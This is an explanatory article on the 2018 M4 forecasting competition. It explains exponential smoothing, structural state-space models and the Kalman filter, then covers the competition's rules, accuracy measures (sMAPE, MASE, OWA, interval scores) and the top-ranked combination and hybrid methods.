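# The M4 forecasting competition and what it shows about component-based and state-space forecasting

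## What are trend, seasonal and state-space models, and how do they forecast?

The researcher Spyros Makridakis and his team ran the M4 forecasting competition in 2018. Entrants forecast how 100,000 time series would continue, and the organisers scored the forecasts against the actual values, which they had withheld. Many of the methods split a series into a few parts, such as a trend and a seasonal pattern, and extend each part separately. Forecasting of this kind goes back to the 1950s. In its modern form, the state-space model, each part has its own equation and can change at random.

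A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a country's yearly output, a shop's monthly sales or the hourly load on a power grid. A forecaster uses the measurements so far to predict the next few. The forecast horizon is how many periods ahead the forecast is, so a forecast of June's sales made at the end of March has a horizon of three months.

### Splitting a series into components

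Trend, seasonal and state-space models mainly describe a series using four components. The level is the value around which the series currently moves. The trend is how the level changes over time, and its slope is the growth per period. The seasonal component is a pattern that repeats over a fixed span, such as twelve months or four quarters. The irregular component, or noise, is whatever remains.

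Durbin (2004), in *Introduction to state space time series analysis*, begins with the monthly number of car drivers killed or seriously injured on the roads of Great Britain from 1969 to 1984. The trend rises, then falls, then flattens. Casualties are high in winter and low in summer, and they drop suddenly in early 1983, coinciding with a new seat belt law. Durbin writes the series as the sum of a trend, a seasonal component, possibly a longer cycle, the effects of outside variables such as the petrol price, the effect of the law, and noise. Most forecasting models keep only the trend, the seasonal component and the noise.

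Components can combine by addition or by multiplication. Suppose a shop's level is 100 and December adds 20. If the level later doubles to 200, an additive seasonal component gives 220 for December, while a multiplicative one treats the increase as 20 per cent and gives 240. The textbook page *Holt-Winters' seasonal method* recommends the additive form when the seasonal swings stay roughly the same size through the series. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, which is one reason Durbin's casualty figures are in logs. The multiplicative form requires the data and all the predictions to be strictly positive, as SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* notes.

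### Exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing tracks a level and nothing else. After each new observation yₜ it computes

- ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁

where ℓₜ is the new level and α is a weight, usually between 0 and 1. The forecast for every horizon is ℓₜ, a flat line. Since ℓₜ₋₁ came from the same rule, ℓₜ is really an average of the whole past, with weight α on the latest value, α(1 − α) on the one before, α(1 − α)² on the one before that, and so on. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, measures the memory of such an average by the age at which (1 − α) to that power has fallen to about a tenth. With α at 0.5 that takes a little over three periods, and with α at 0.1 about twenty-two.

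The same rule can be written using the forecast error, eₜ = yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁, as ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + αeₜ. The level moves by a fixed fraction, α, of the latest error.

A flat line is a poor forecast for a series that grows. Holt's method, from 1957, therefore adds a slope bₜ:

- level: ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)
- slope: bₜ = β\*(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β\*)bₜ₋₁
- forecast h periods ahead: ℓₜ + h·bₜ

The method adds the old slope to the old level, then mixes the result with the new observation. The slope is a smoothed average of the level's recent changes. Two variants differ only in how they treat the slope. A damped trend shrinks it with each further step ahead. *Models for optimising the theta method and their relationship to state space* (Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2016) describes the Theta method as simple smoothing plus a constant drift equal to half the slope of a straight line fitted to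 the data.

Winters extended Holt's method to seasonal data in 1960. With m seasons in the year, the additive version, which appears with slightly different letters in Minitab's *What are the level, trend, and seasonal components for Winters' method?*, is

- level: ℓₜ = α(yₜ − sₜ₋ₘ) + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)
- slope: bₜ = β\*(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β\*)bₜ₋₁
- seasonal: sₜ = γ\*(yₜ − ℓₜ) + (1 − γ\*)sₜ₋ₘ

and the forecast is the level, plus h slopes, plus the latest seasonal figure for the season in question. The multiplicative version divides by the seasonal figure where this one subtracts it, and multiplies the forecast by it at the end. All these recursions need starting values. Minitab's software takes the first level and slope from a straight-line regression on time, and the first seasonal figures from a regression on the detrended data.

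Holt-Winters smoothing uses only the forecast error from each new observation to update its level, slope and seasonal figure. In an invented example, the level is 200, the slope is 2 and last year's figure for this quarter is +10, so the forecast is 212. The observation is 216. With α = 0.5, β\* = 0.2 and γ\* = 0.4, the new level is 0.5 × 206 + 0.5 × 202 = 204, the new slope is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4, and the new seasonal figure is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 10 = 10.8. If the forecast had been correct, they would have been 202, 2 and 10. The error of 4 therefore raised the level by 2, the slope by 0.4 and the seasonal figure by 0.8, which are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 of the error. Those fractions are α, αβ\* and (1 − α)γ\*, and they do not depend on the data.

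### Structural models

Holt's rule produces a forecast but doesn't estimate how far off it is likely to be. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* distinguishes a method, which is an algorithm that returns point forecasts, from a statistical model, which is a random process that could have generated the data and so yields a whole distribution for each future value. A state-space model is a statistical model in which state equations describe how unobserved quantities, called states, change from one period to the next, and an observation equation relates those states to the measured series.

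When the states are components, each with a random disturbance of its own, the result is a structural time series model, or unobserved components model. The smallest useful example is the local level model. With a constant drift b added, it reads

- observation: yₜ = ℓₜ + εₜ
- level: ℓₜ₊₁ = ℓₜ + b + ηₜ

Here ℓₜ is the true level, which nobody observes, whereas in a smoothing method it is a computed value. The noise εₜ, with variance R, affects only one observation, while the disturbance ηₜ, with variance Q, permanently shifts the level. Forecasting with this model mainly requires estimating how much of the latest forecast error came from each.

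If Q is zero, the level follows a straight line and the data scatter around it. If R is zero, there is no observation noise, so the series is a random walk with drift and the best forecast is the last value plus b for each period ahead. If the drift also changes over time, through bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + ζₜ, the result is the local linear trend model. Pedregal (2022), in *Automatic Identification and Forecasting of Structural Unobserved Components Models with UComp*, treats the random walk with drift, the local linear trend and the straight line as special cases of one damped-trend equation, which is convenient for software that has to choose between them.

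Adding a seasonal component leads to the basic structural model, which Andrew Harvey set out in a book of 1989 and reviewed later in a survey, Harvey (2006), in *Seasonality and unobserved components models*. In its simplest version the equations are

- observation: yₜ = ℓₜ + sₜ + εₜ
- level: ℓₜ₊₁ = ℓₜ + bₜ + ηₜ
- slope: bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + ζₜ
- seasonal: sₜ₊₁ = −(sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋ₘ₊₂) + ωₜ

with all four disturbances uncorrelated with one another. The seasonal line looks odd at first. It follows from a requirement that a fixed seasonal pattern should sum to zero over a year, since otherwise part of the level would be hiding in it. If the last three quarters had effects of +6, −2 and −7, the coming quarter must contribute +3 to bring the total to zero, and ωₜ lets it miss by a random amount. The larger the variance of ωₜ relative to the other variances, the faster the pattern changes and the faster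 old years lose their weight. In the forecasts ωₜ is zero, so the latest pattern repeats unchanged.

Harvey considers this single-shock seasonal useful for teaching, but in practice he usually prefers a version in which each season's effect follows its own random walk, with the effects constrained to sum to zero. The pattern can also be built from sine and cosine waves, using six for monthly data, with periods of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 months, and two for quarterly data. If the pattern never changes, the full set of waves and the season-by-season version give identical results.

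Durbin puts the components of any such model into one list, the state vector, and writes both layers as matrix equations. Adding a cycle, a second seasonal pattern or a regression on petrol prices only makes the list longer. This is useful because one algorithm works for every model of this form.

### One update of the Kalman filter

That algorithm is the Kalman filter. For the local level model with a known drift, it tracks two numbers. The first, aₜ, is the expected level given the data up to t − 1, and the second, Pₜ, is the variance of the error in that expectation. When yₜ is observed, the filter updates both numbers as follows.

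1. Find the forecast error, vₜ = yₜ − aₜ.
2. Find the variance that such an error should have, Fₜ = Pₜ + R. Uncertainty about the level and noise in the observation both feed into it.
3. Divide to get the gain, Kₜ = Pₜ / Fₜ. This is the share of the expected error variance that comes from not knowing the level.
4. Correct the level to aₜ + Kₜvₜ. The variance of the corrected figure is (1 − Kₜ)Pₜ, smaller than before.
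5. Move on one period: aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + Kₜvₜ + b, and Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − Kₜ)Pₜ + Q. The level may have shifted in the meantime, so the variance grows again by Q.

When the observations are noisy, R is large, the gain is small, and a big error barely moves the level. When the level varies a lot from one period to the next, P is large and the gain approaches 1. The observations enter only in steps 1, 4 and 5, through the error. The variances and the gain depend only on R, Q and the starting variance, so one could compute every gain before seeing any data. In a model with more components, aₜ becomes a vector and the gain becomes a column with one number for each component, and a single error again moves every component.

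In practice R and Q are unknown, and Pedregal says the usual way to estimate them is maximum likelihood. For any trial values of R and Q, running the filter through the series gives the errors vₜ and their variances Fₜ. The best values are those that minimize the sum of log Fₜ + vₜ²/Fₜ over the series. The fraction penalizes errors that are large relative to their variance, and the logarithm penalizes large variances, which would otherwise make the fraction small.

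The smoother, a companion to the filter, works backwards from the end of the series and re-estimates each past state using the later observations as well. Statisticians use it to describe the past, for example to adjust a published series for seasonality. Forecasting needs only the filter's estimate of the final state.

### A worked forecast

This example uses an observation noise variance of R = 1, a level disturbance variance of Q = 0.5 and, for now, no drift. Shephard starts the filter from the first observation, so the next period's predicted level has a variance of R + Q = 1.5. The gain is then 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The variance for the following period is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.1, and its gain is 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. One more round gives 1.024 and 0.506, so both the variance and the gain are settling down.

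They settle where an update leaves the variance unchanged. With R = 1, that means P = P/(P + 1) + 0.5, which P = 1 solves. The steady gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. From then on, each update is aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + 0.5vₜ, which is simple exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.5. Shephard credits this link between the local level model and exponential smoothing to a 1960 paper by the economist John Muth.

The steady gain depends only on the ratio q = Q/R and equals (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2. A ratio of 0.01 gives a weight of about 0.10, a ratio of 2 gives 0.73, and a ratio of 10 gives 0.92. The smoothing weight thus reflects how much the level changes compared with the noise around it.

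Now suppose the filter has settled, the predicted level for period 1 is 100, and three invented observations arrive.

| Period | Predicted level | Observation | Error | Correction | Next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104 | 4 | 2 | 102 |
| 2 | 102 | 100 | −2 | −1 | 101 |
| 3 | 101 | 107 | 6 | 3 | 104 |

Durbin advises treating future periods as missing observations. To forecast periods 4, 5 and 6, we therefore keep running the filter with the error and the gain set to zero. The level stays at 104, so all three forecasts are 104, but the level's variance rises by Q each period, from 1 to 1.5 to 2. Adding the noise variance of 1 gives forecast variances of 2, 2.5 and 3. If the disturbances are normal, the 95 per cent intervals are 104 plus or minus 2.8, 3.1 and 3.4.

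With a known drift of 1 per period, the predictions for periods 2 and 3 become 103 and 102.5, and the forecasts for periods 4 to 6 are 105.75, 106.75 and 107.75. The intervals are as wide as before, which is too narrow in practice because a forecaster has to estimate the drift and may get it wrong.

### One source of error or several

The local level model has two random terms and simple smoothing has only one error, so their agreement looks like a coincidence. It is possible, though, to build a proper statistical model around the single error. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, a review of the field, called the invention of such models its most important theoretical advance in the twenty years since his previous survey. The family goes by the name ETS, for error, trend and seasonal. Side by side, with the level now dated to the end of each period, the two versions are:

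| | Several sources of error (structural) | Single source of error (ETS) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + εₜ | yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + εₜ |
| Level | ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + ηₜ | ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + αεₜ |

The surprise in the data and the shift in the level are independent in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column they are the same random number on different scales. For the worked example, the ETS version has α = 0.5 and an error variance of 2, so the shock to the level has variance 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, as before. *The admissible parameter space for exponential smoothing models* (Hyndman, Akram and Archibald, 2007) gives a formula for forecast variances that reduces here to 2 × (1 + 0.25(h − 1)), which gives the same 2, 2.5 and 3. The two models cannot be distinguished using data from this series, however much is available.

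The two models do differ in how precisely the level can be known. In the structural model, the variance of the current level after each update is (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and it never falls below that however long the series is. In the single-error model, anyone who knows yesterday's level can calculate today's error from the observation, and so knows today's level exactly. Uncertainty about the starting level fades with time, so the estimated states converge to the true ones. Ord, Snyder and colleagues (2005), in *Time Series Forecasting*, count this convergence among the attractions of the approach. It is convenient mathematically, but it is a weaker reason to believe that the level of a real series is knowable.

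The versions allow different ranges of smoothing weights. In the structural model the weight is P/(P + R), which cannot exceed 1 because variances cannot be negative. The single-error model allows larger weights. Hyndman and colleagues show that it is stable for any α between 0 and 2, meaning that the distant past has a negligible effect on the present level, though forecasters commonly restrict α to the range from 0 to 1. With a weight of 1.3, an observation 10 above the forecast raises the level by 13. Such a weight makes sense for a series whose movements tend to continue in the same direction.

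The changes from one period to the next show why independent shocks rule this out. In the structural model, the change yₜ − yₜ₋₁ equals ηₜ₋₁ + εₜ − εₜ₋₁. Each noise term ε appears in two successive changes with opposite signs, so a reading that is too high by chance produces a rise and then a fall. The correlation between neighbouring changes is therefore −R/(Q + 2R), which always lies between −0.5 and 0. In the worked example it is −1/2.5 = −0.4. In the ETS model, the change is εₜ − (1 − α)εₜ₋₁. The correlation is again −0.4 when α = 0.5, but it is positive when α exceeds 1.

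That last expression is an ARIMA model, the third of the classic families. An ARIMA model differences a series, which means replacing its values with the changes between them, and then forecasts from past values and past errors. Its label gives the number of past values, rounds of differencing and past errors, in that order. Simple exponential smoothing is ARIMA(0,1,1), with a coefficient of α − 1 on the past error, or −0.5 in the example (some books flip the sign). Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) note in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* that Holt's method is ARIMA(0,2,2). The local level model is also ARIMA(0,1,1), but only with a coefficient between −1 and 0.

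The textbook chapter *Conventional State Space Models* generalises this point to linear models with normal disturbances and fixed coefficients. Every structural model of this kind has an equivalent ARIMA model, and every ARIMA model has an equivalent single-error form, but some ARIMA models have no structural equivalent with independent disturbances. Structural models with independent disturbances are therefore less flexible than single-error models, even though they have more error terms. The chapter adds that single-error models are easier to extend to multiplicative components. However, multiplicative seasonal smoothing has no ARIMA equivalent, according to SAS.

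How much the restriction limits forecasting is a matter of judgement. For the level alone, it matters only when successive changes are positively correlated, and a forecaster with such a series can add a slope. The difference is larger for seasonal models. Both the basic structural model and additive Holt-Winters smoothing reduce to seasonal ARIMA models of the same order, but with different constraints on the coefficients, and *Conventional State Space Models* finds no way to match the two unless the structural model's seasonal pattern is fixed. Hyndman and colleagues find that the smoothing models cover a much larger range of seasonal behaviour, and argue that they forecast better when the pattern changes rapidly.

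Constraints are also useful. Harvey counts four parameters in the basic structural model and m + 2 in the corresponding unrestricted ARIMA model, or fourteen for monthly data. On a short series, having ten fewer parameters to estimate may be much more useful than a wider choice of patterns. Harvey also notes that the best-known seasonal ARIMA model, the "airline model", which has only two coefficients, is close to the structural model when the slope and seasonal pattern hardly change.

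Durbin argues for structural models over ARIMA because, in his description, ARIMA modelling is a black box that takes no account of the structure behind the data. It removes the trend and the seasonal by differencing, though people often want to see them, and quite different ARIMA models may fit the same series equally well. It also handles missing observations and calendar effects badly. These are good reasons for a statistical office to prefer components, though different component values can underlie identical forecasts. They are weaker reasons to expect smaller forecast errors. Two models with the same ARIMA form and parameter values give the same forecasts, so any difference in accuracy has to come from the constraints, the parameter estimation, or the choice of components.

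### Local and global methods

Every method described so far is local, meaning that it estimates its weights or variances only from the series it is forecasting. Given a thousand series, it estimates a separate α for each, without using information from the others. (In "local level model", "local" means only that the level can differ from one date to another.) A global method estimates some or all of its parameters from many series together. The typical example is a neural network trained on the whole collection, but a method that uses a single smoothing weight, chosen to work best across all thousand series, is also global. Pooling is appealing when the series are short and similar, because a dozen yearly observations are hardly enough to estimate a level, a slope and their variances. When the series differ, the shared parameters may suit none of them well. A method can also combine the two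 approaches by estimating a level and seasonal pattern for each series and sharing the remaining parameters across series.

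## What did the M4 competition measure, and how?

Theory does not settle whether shared parameters or a second source of error lead to better forecasts, and Makridakis has tested such questions on large collections of real series since the 1970s. In 1979 he and Michèle Hibon compared methods on 111 series and found that simple ones did at least as well as ARIMA models, which statisticians then favoured. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that simple exponential smoothing beat ARIMA by 2.61 per cent. Statisticians objected, and one suggested that Makridakis and Hibon did not know how to fit ARIMA models properly, according to Rob Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. The two responded with a contest that anyone could enter. This first M competition, published in 1982, had 1,001 series and 15 methods, plus nine variations. The University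 of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page lists its conclusions: complex methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, averages of several methods beat the individual methods on average, and the ranking depends on both the accuracy measure and the horizon.

The second competition, published in 1993, had only 29 series but ran in real time, and entrants could question the companies that supplied the data. Its results were similar. M3, published in 2000, had 3,003 series and 24 methods, and the Theta method came first. Its organisers again concluded that simple methods compete well with complex ones. Hyndman is less sure, because the other outstanding entry, the commercial program ForecastPro, used a complicated procedure to choose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models. The only neural network in M3 did poorly. Researchers then tested new methods on the same 3,003 series for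 almost twenty years. In the special issue's editorial, *The M4 competition*, Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) concede that forecasting methods now tend to overfit those series.

### Dates and rules

M4 ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018. Makridakis organised it at the University of Nicosia with the Forecasting and Strategy Unit of the National Technical University of Athens. Entrants could add a 95 per cent prediction interval to each forecast. The organisers released the actual values on 4 July, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. The prizes totalled €27,000. They included €5,000 from Uber for a student entry and €2,000 from Amazon for the best reproducible method, according to the university's announcement, *Machine Learning vs. Statistical Methods A Key Focus*.

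Hyndman criticised the first plan in *M4 Forecasting Competition* (2017), a post on R-bloggers, because it had no daily or hourly data and no leaderboard. He also wanted entrants to supply a full probability distribution for each future value. Makridakis replied on the same site, in a post also titled *M4 Forecasting Competition*, that this would exclude more than 95 per cent of methods, and settled for intervals. Hyndman reported in *M4 Forecasting Competition update* (2017) that by December the organisers had added weekly, daily and hourly series and a score for the intervals, and would require most competitors to publish their code. The competition still had no leaderboard, so entrants could check their methods only by holding back some of the training data.

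### The 100,000 series

The organisers drew the series at random from a database of about 900,000. Castle and colleagues, who entered the competition, give these properties for the data that entrants received:

| Frequency | Series | Share of all series | Forecast horizon | Shortest series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 23.0% | 6 years | 13 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 24.0% | 8 quarters | 16 |
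| Monthly | 48,000 | 48.0% | 18 months | 42 |
| Weekly | 359 | 0.4% | 13 weeks | 80 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 4.2% | 14 days | 93 |
| Hourly | 414 | 0.4% | 48 hours | 700 |

Some later papers give larger minimum lengths, such as 19 for yearly series, because they count the six values the organisers withheld. The longest yearly series has 835 observations. A complete entry contained about 1.28 million point forecasts, two thirds of them for monthly series.

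Each series had a frequency label and belonged to one of six categories: demographic, finance, industry, macro, micro or other. Entrants did not know what a series measured or which dates it covered. Castle and colleagues explain that this prevented entrants from using knowledge of the subject and made it hard to use one series to help forecast another, because some series may run ahead of others in time. It was also unclear whether a "daily" series had a five-day or seven-day week. However, a team from the University of Tartu noticed that some of the daily series were highly correlated, and came second on the daily data.

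One of the main attractions of structural models is that they can include outside variables. Durbin's model of road casualties, for example, includes the petrol price and the seat belt law. Nobody could add such terms to the M4 series, which had no names or dates. M4 therefore tested how well methods extrapolate a series from its own past, and its results don't measure the value of outside variables.

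### The benchmarks and the number of methods

The organisers ran ten benchmarks. Three were naive forecasts: the last value, the last value from the same season, and Naive2, which carries the last seasonally adjusted value forward and puts the seasonal pattern back. For yearly data, Naive2 is just the last value. Three more were simple, Holt and damped-trend exponential smoothing, and Comb averaged those three. The others were the Theta method and two basic neural networks. Where a test detected seasonality, the statistical benchmarks used seasonally adjusted data, and the adjustment always assumed a multiplicative seasonal pattern.

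In *Forecasting with sktime*, Löning and Király (2020) rebuilt M4 methods in different software. Their naive forecasts matched the published results exactly and their statistical forecasts differed slightly, but their machine learning models were much more accurate than the originals. The two neural benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to what neural networks could do in 2018. Löning and Király also object that M4 ranked local and global methods together without distinguishing them. A global method's errors on different series are not independent, which makes its average score less reliable, and some local methods could easily have used the other series too.

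Published counts of the methods in M4 differ. The subtitle of *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), the full account of the results, gives 61 forecasting methods. Petropoulos and Makridakis count 49 submissions, as does SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). The other twelve are most likely the ten benchmarks plus ETS and automatic ARIMA, which the organisers also ran for comparison. An earlier paper by the same three organisers, *The M4 competition* (2018), is often cited for a different count, of twelve combinations among the 17 most accurate methods.

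The journal printed a two-page erratum to the 2018 paper in 2021. The same issue has two-page errata to at least two other articles, so this one was more likely part of a routine batch than a correction to the M4 results. The totals in the next part reproduce the published scores.

### sMAPE, MASE and OWA

M4 scored point forecasts with two measures. For a series with T training observations and H forecasts ŷₜ, they are

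- sMAPE = (100/H) × Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / ((|yₜ| + |ŷₜ|)/2)
- MASE = (1/H) × Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / D

where both sums run over the H forecast periods. D is the average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the training data, or how much the series used to change over m periods. The organisers set m to 12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly, 24 for hourly and 1 for everything else. Castle and colleagues learned these values only after the competition had closed.

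The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, expresses each error as a percentage of the average of the actual value and the forecast. An ordinary percentage error divides by the actual value alone, so it becomes enormous when the actual value is close to zero. The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, divides the errors by the average size of past changes in the series. Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed it in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006) and considered it the best measure available. Suppose a yearly series has changed by 5 a year on average, and the forecast is 110 but the actual value is 100. The sMAPE is 10/105, or 9.5 per cent, and the MASE is 10/5, or 2.

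The ranking used the overall weighted average, OWA. To calculate it, the organisers averaged each measure over all 100,000 series, divided by the same average for Naive2, and took the mean of the two ratios:

- OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2)

Naive2 therefore has an OWA of exactly 1, and lower values are better. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) reprints the averages needed to check the published figures.

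| | sMAPE | MASE | sMAPE ratio | MASE ratio | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 11.374 | 1.536 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Comb | 12.555 | 1.663 | 0.926 | 0.870 | 0.898 |
| Naive2 | 13.564 | 1.912 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The winner's errors were thus about 18 per cent smaller than Naive2's, averaged over the two measures, and 16.1 per cent smaller on sMAPE alone. Makridakis and Petropoulos give the sMAPE improvement as 19.3 per cent because they divide the gap by the winner's error instead of Naive2's. For their other headline figure, an improvement of 9.4 per cent over Comb, they divide by Comb's error, so the two percentages are not comparable.

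The official score averages errors across series before dividing by the average for Naive2, and this order can change which method looks better. In an invented example with two series, Naive2 has an sMAPE of 2 on one and 20 on the other, while another method has 4 and 16. Comparing the totals, 22 and 20, makes the other method look 9 per cent better. Averaging the ratios for the separate series, 2 and 0.8, gives 1.4 and makes it look 40 per cent worse. *Optimizing accuracy and diversity* (2023) sets out both versions and credits the series-by-series one to Lichtendahl and Winkler. Neither is obviously right. The official version gives most weight to series that are hard to forecast, whereas the alternative can become very large if Naive2 happens to forecast one series almost perfectly. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) mention another proposal, a geometric mean of error ratios, in which doubling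 the error on one series and halving it on another cancel out.

### Which series count most

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95 per cent of the collection, so they determine the ranking, but their weights in the OWA are not proportional to their numbers. The next table shows how much each frequency contributes to Naive2's total on each measure, calculated from the averages by frequency.

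| Frequency | Share of series | Share of sMAPE | Share of MASE | Weight in OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23% | 28% | 48% | 38% |
| Quarterly | 24% | 19% | 17% | 18% |
| Monthly | 48% | 51% | 27% | 39% |
| Weekly, daily and hourly | 5% | 2% | 8% | 5% |

Yearly series count almost as much as monthly ones, though there are fewer than half as many, mainly because their forecasts extend further ahead. In all three large groups, MASE divides forecast errors by the average change over one year, but the forecasts cover six years for yearly series, two years for quarterly series and a year and a half for monthly series. Naive2's MASE is therefore 3.97 on yearly data, 1.37 on quarterly data and 1.06 on monthly data. A method that cut Naive2's errors by a tenth on the yearly series alone would have an OWA of about 0.962. Since yearly series have no seasonal pattern, well over a third of the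 score depends only on how a method handles level and trend.

Hourly series have little effect on the overall score. Comb's OWA on them was 1.556, or 56 per cent worse than Naive2, while the winner's was 0.440. Yet if Comb had used the winner's hourly forecasts, its overall OWA would have fallen only from 0.898 to 0.892. For electricity load or web traffic, the hourly results are worth examining separately, though they cover only 414 series.

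### Scoring the intervals

M4 was the first of the M competitions to score prediction intervals. If an interval runs from L to U, its score is

- U − L, when the actual value falls inside
- U − L + 40 × (distance from the nearest bound), when it falls outside

The mean scaled interval score, MSIS, averages this over the forecasts and divides by the same D as MASE. In a series with D = 5, an interval from 90 to 110 scores 20/5 = 4 if the outcome falls inside it. If the outcome is 113, the score is (20 + 40 × 3)/5 = 28.

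The penalty multiplier of 40 is 2/α, with α = 0.05 for a 95 per cent interval. It gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the interval they believe. Raising the upper bound by one unit always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by about 40 whenever the outcome would have been above the bound. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome exceeds one in 40, or 2.5 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, so the best interval leaves 2.5 per cent of outcomes on each side, as a 95 per cent interval should. The organisers also reported how far each method's coverage was from 95 per cent. This figure is easier to interpret but doesn't measure width, so a method could achieve perfect coverage with intervals that were far too wide on most series and far too narrow on the rest.

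### Weaknesses of the measures

sMAPE is symmetric only in the sense that swapping the actual value and the forecast leaves the result unchanged. Forecasts that are equally far above and below the actual value get different errors. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 110 has an error of 9.5 per cent, but a forecast of 90 has an error of 10/95, or 10.5 per cent. The gap widens as the errors grow, so a forecast of 200 has an error of 66.7 per cent and a forecast of 0 has an error of 200 per cent. Castle and colleagues conclude that sMAPE favours forecasts that are too high. For growing series, this slightly benefits methods that extend the trend too far.

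A second problem with sMAPE is that it depends on where zero is. An error of 1 on an actual value of 10 is about 10 per cent, but adding 1,000 to the whole series reduces it to 0.1 per cent, although the forecasting problem is the same. Adding a constant does not change MASE, but MASE can become large on series that grow by a steady percentage, because D includes the small early changes. Suppose a series grows by 5 per cent a year from 10 to 1,000, which takes about 94 years. Its average yearly change is about 10.5, but the next change will be 50, so a forecast of no change has a MASE of almost 5 after a single year. Castle and colleagues find that the expected MASE of such a forecast increases roughly in proportion to the length of the series. Long, growing series therefore weigh heavily in the average.

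Stephan Kolassa raised a more basic objection in an invited commentary on M4, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020). Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability of every outcome has to choose a single number to report, and the best choice depends on the error measure. A later commentary, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), gives an example with a skewed distribution whose mean is 2. The forecast with the smallest expected error is the mean for squared error, the median (about 1.68) for absolute error, and only 0.69 for ordinary percentage error.

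MASE is a scaled absolute error, so on any one series, forecasting the median is expected to score best. A forecaster who models the logarithm of sales and simply converts the forecast back will often be close to the median and do well on MASE, but will underestimate average sales. A shop that needs to forecast total sales over many products needs the mean, which M4 did not test. When the distribution is symmetric, the mean and the median are the same, so this problem mostly disappears.

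Tilmann Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that comparisons can be badly misleading unless the measure matches the forecasting task, and he advised telling forecasters the measure in advance. M4 largely did this, and several entrants tuned their methods to the official score, OWA. That is fair in a competition, but it partly explains their success, which may not carry over to a user who weighs errors differently.

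The evidence is mixed on how much the choice of measure affects the ranking of methods. In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) applied the same methods to the M1, M3 and M4 data. Simple exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data, the best method in M1, remained competitive with other single methods on the percentage measures but did poorly on MASE. This is probably partly because MASE gives a lot of weight to yearly series, where the method's flat forecasts miss six years of growth. However, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical comparison based on average ranks, found only small discrepancies between measures. The choice of measure is unlikely to explain large gaps in M4, such as the winner's lead over Comb on both sMAPE and MASE, but it could explain differences in the third decimal of the OWA.

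M4 also scored each series over a single stretch of time. Castle and colleagues moved the forecast date across the last twelve observations of the yearly series and found that the ranking of methods could change. The results varied about as much in M4, with 23,000 yearly series, as in M3, with 645, so the larger number of series did not make the rankings correspondingly more certain. For this reason, researchers who still use the data sometimes add forecast dates. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares Google's TimesFM-3 with classical models, tests them on the monthly series from three dates but calculates the OWA against the official Naive2 only for the last, which M4 used.

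## Which methods did best, and why did combinations beat single models?

Seventeen entries beat Comb, the organisers' average of three exponential smoothing methods. Twelve of them combined mostly statistical forecasts (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018, *International Journal of Forecasting*). Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, and combinations took the next five places. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues came second with the method they describe in *FFORMA* (2020). Pawlikowski and Chorowska, who wrote *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (2018), came third with a colleague. Petropoulos and Svetunkov came sixth with *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (2020).

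*A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) lists the ten leading entries by their percentage improvement over Comb. Most of the table below comes from applying those percentages to Comb's scores. The figures for the best machine-learning entry come from the organisers' results.

| Rank | Entry | Type | sMAPE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smyl | Hybrid | 11.4 | 0.821 |
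| 2 | Montero-Manso and colleagues | Combination | 11.7 | 0.838 |
| 3 | Pawlikowski and colleagues | Combination | 11.8 | 0.841 |
| 4 | Jaganathan and Prakash | Combination | 11.7 | 0.842 |
| 5 | Fiorucci and Louzada | Combination | 11.8 | 0.843 |
| 6 | Petropoulos and Svetunkov | Combination | 11.9 | 0.848 |
| 8 | Legaki and Koutsouri | Best single statistical model | 12.0 | 0.861 |
| 23 | Trotta | Best pure machine learning | 12.9 | 0.915 |
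| – | Comb | Benchmark | 12.6 | 0.898 |
| – | Naive2 | Benchmark | 13.6 | 1.000 |

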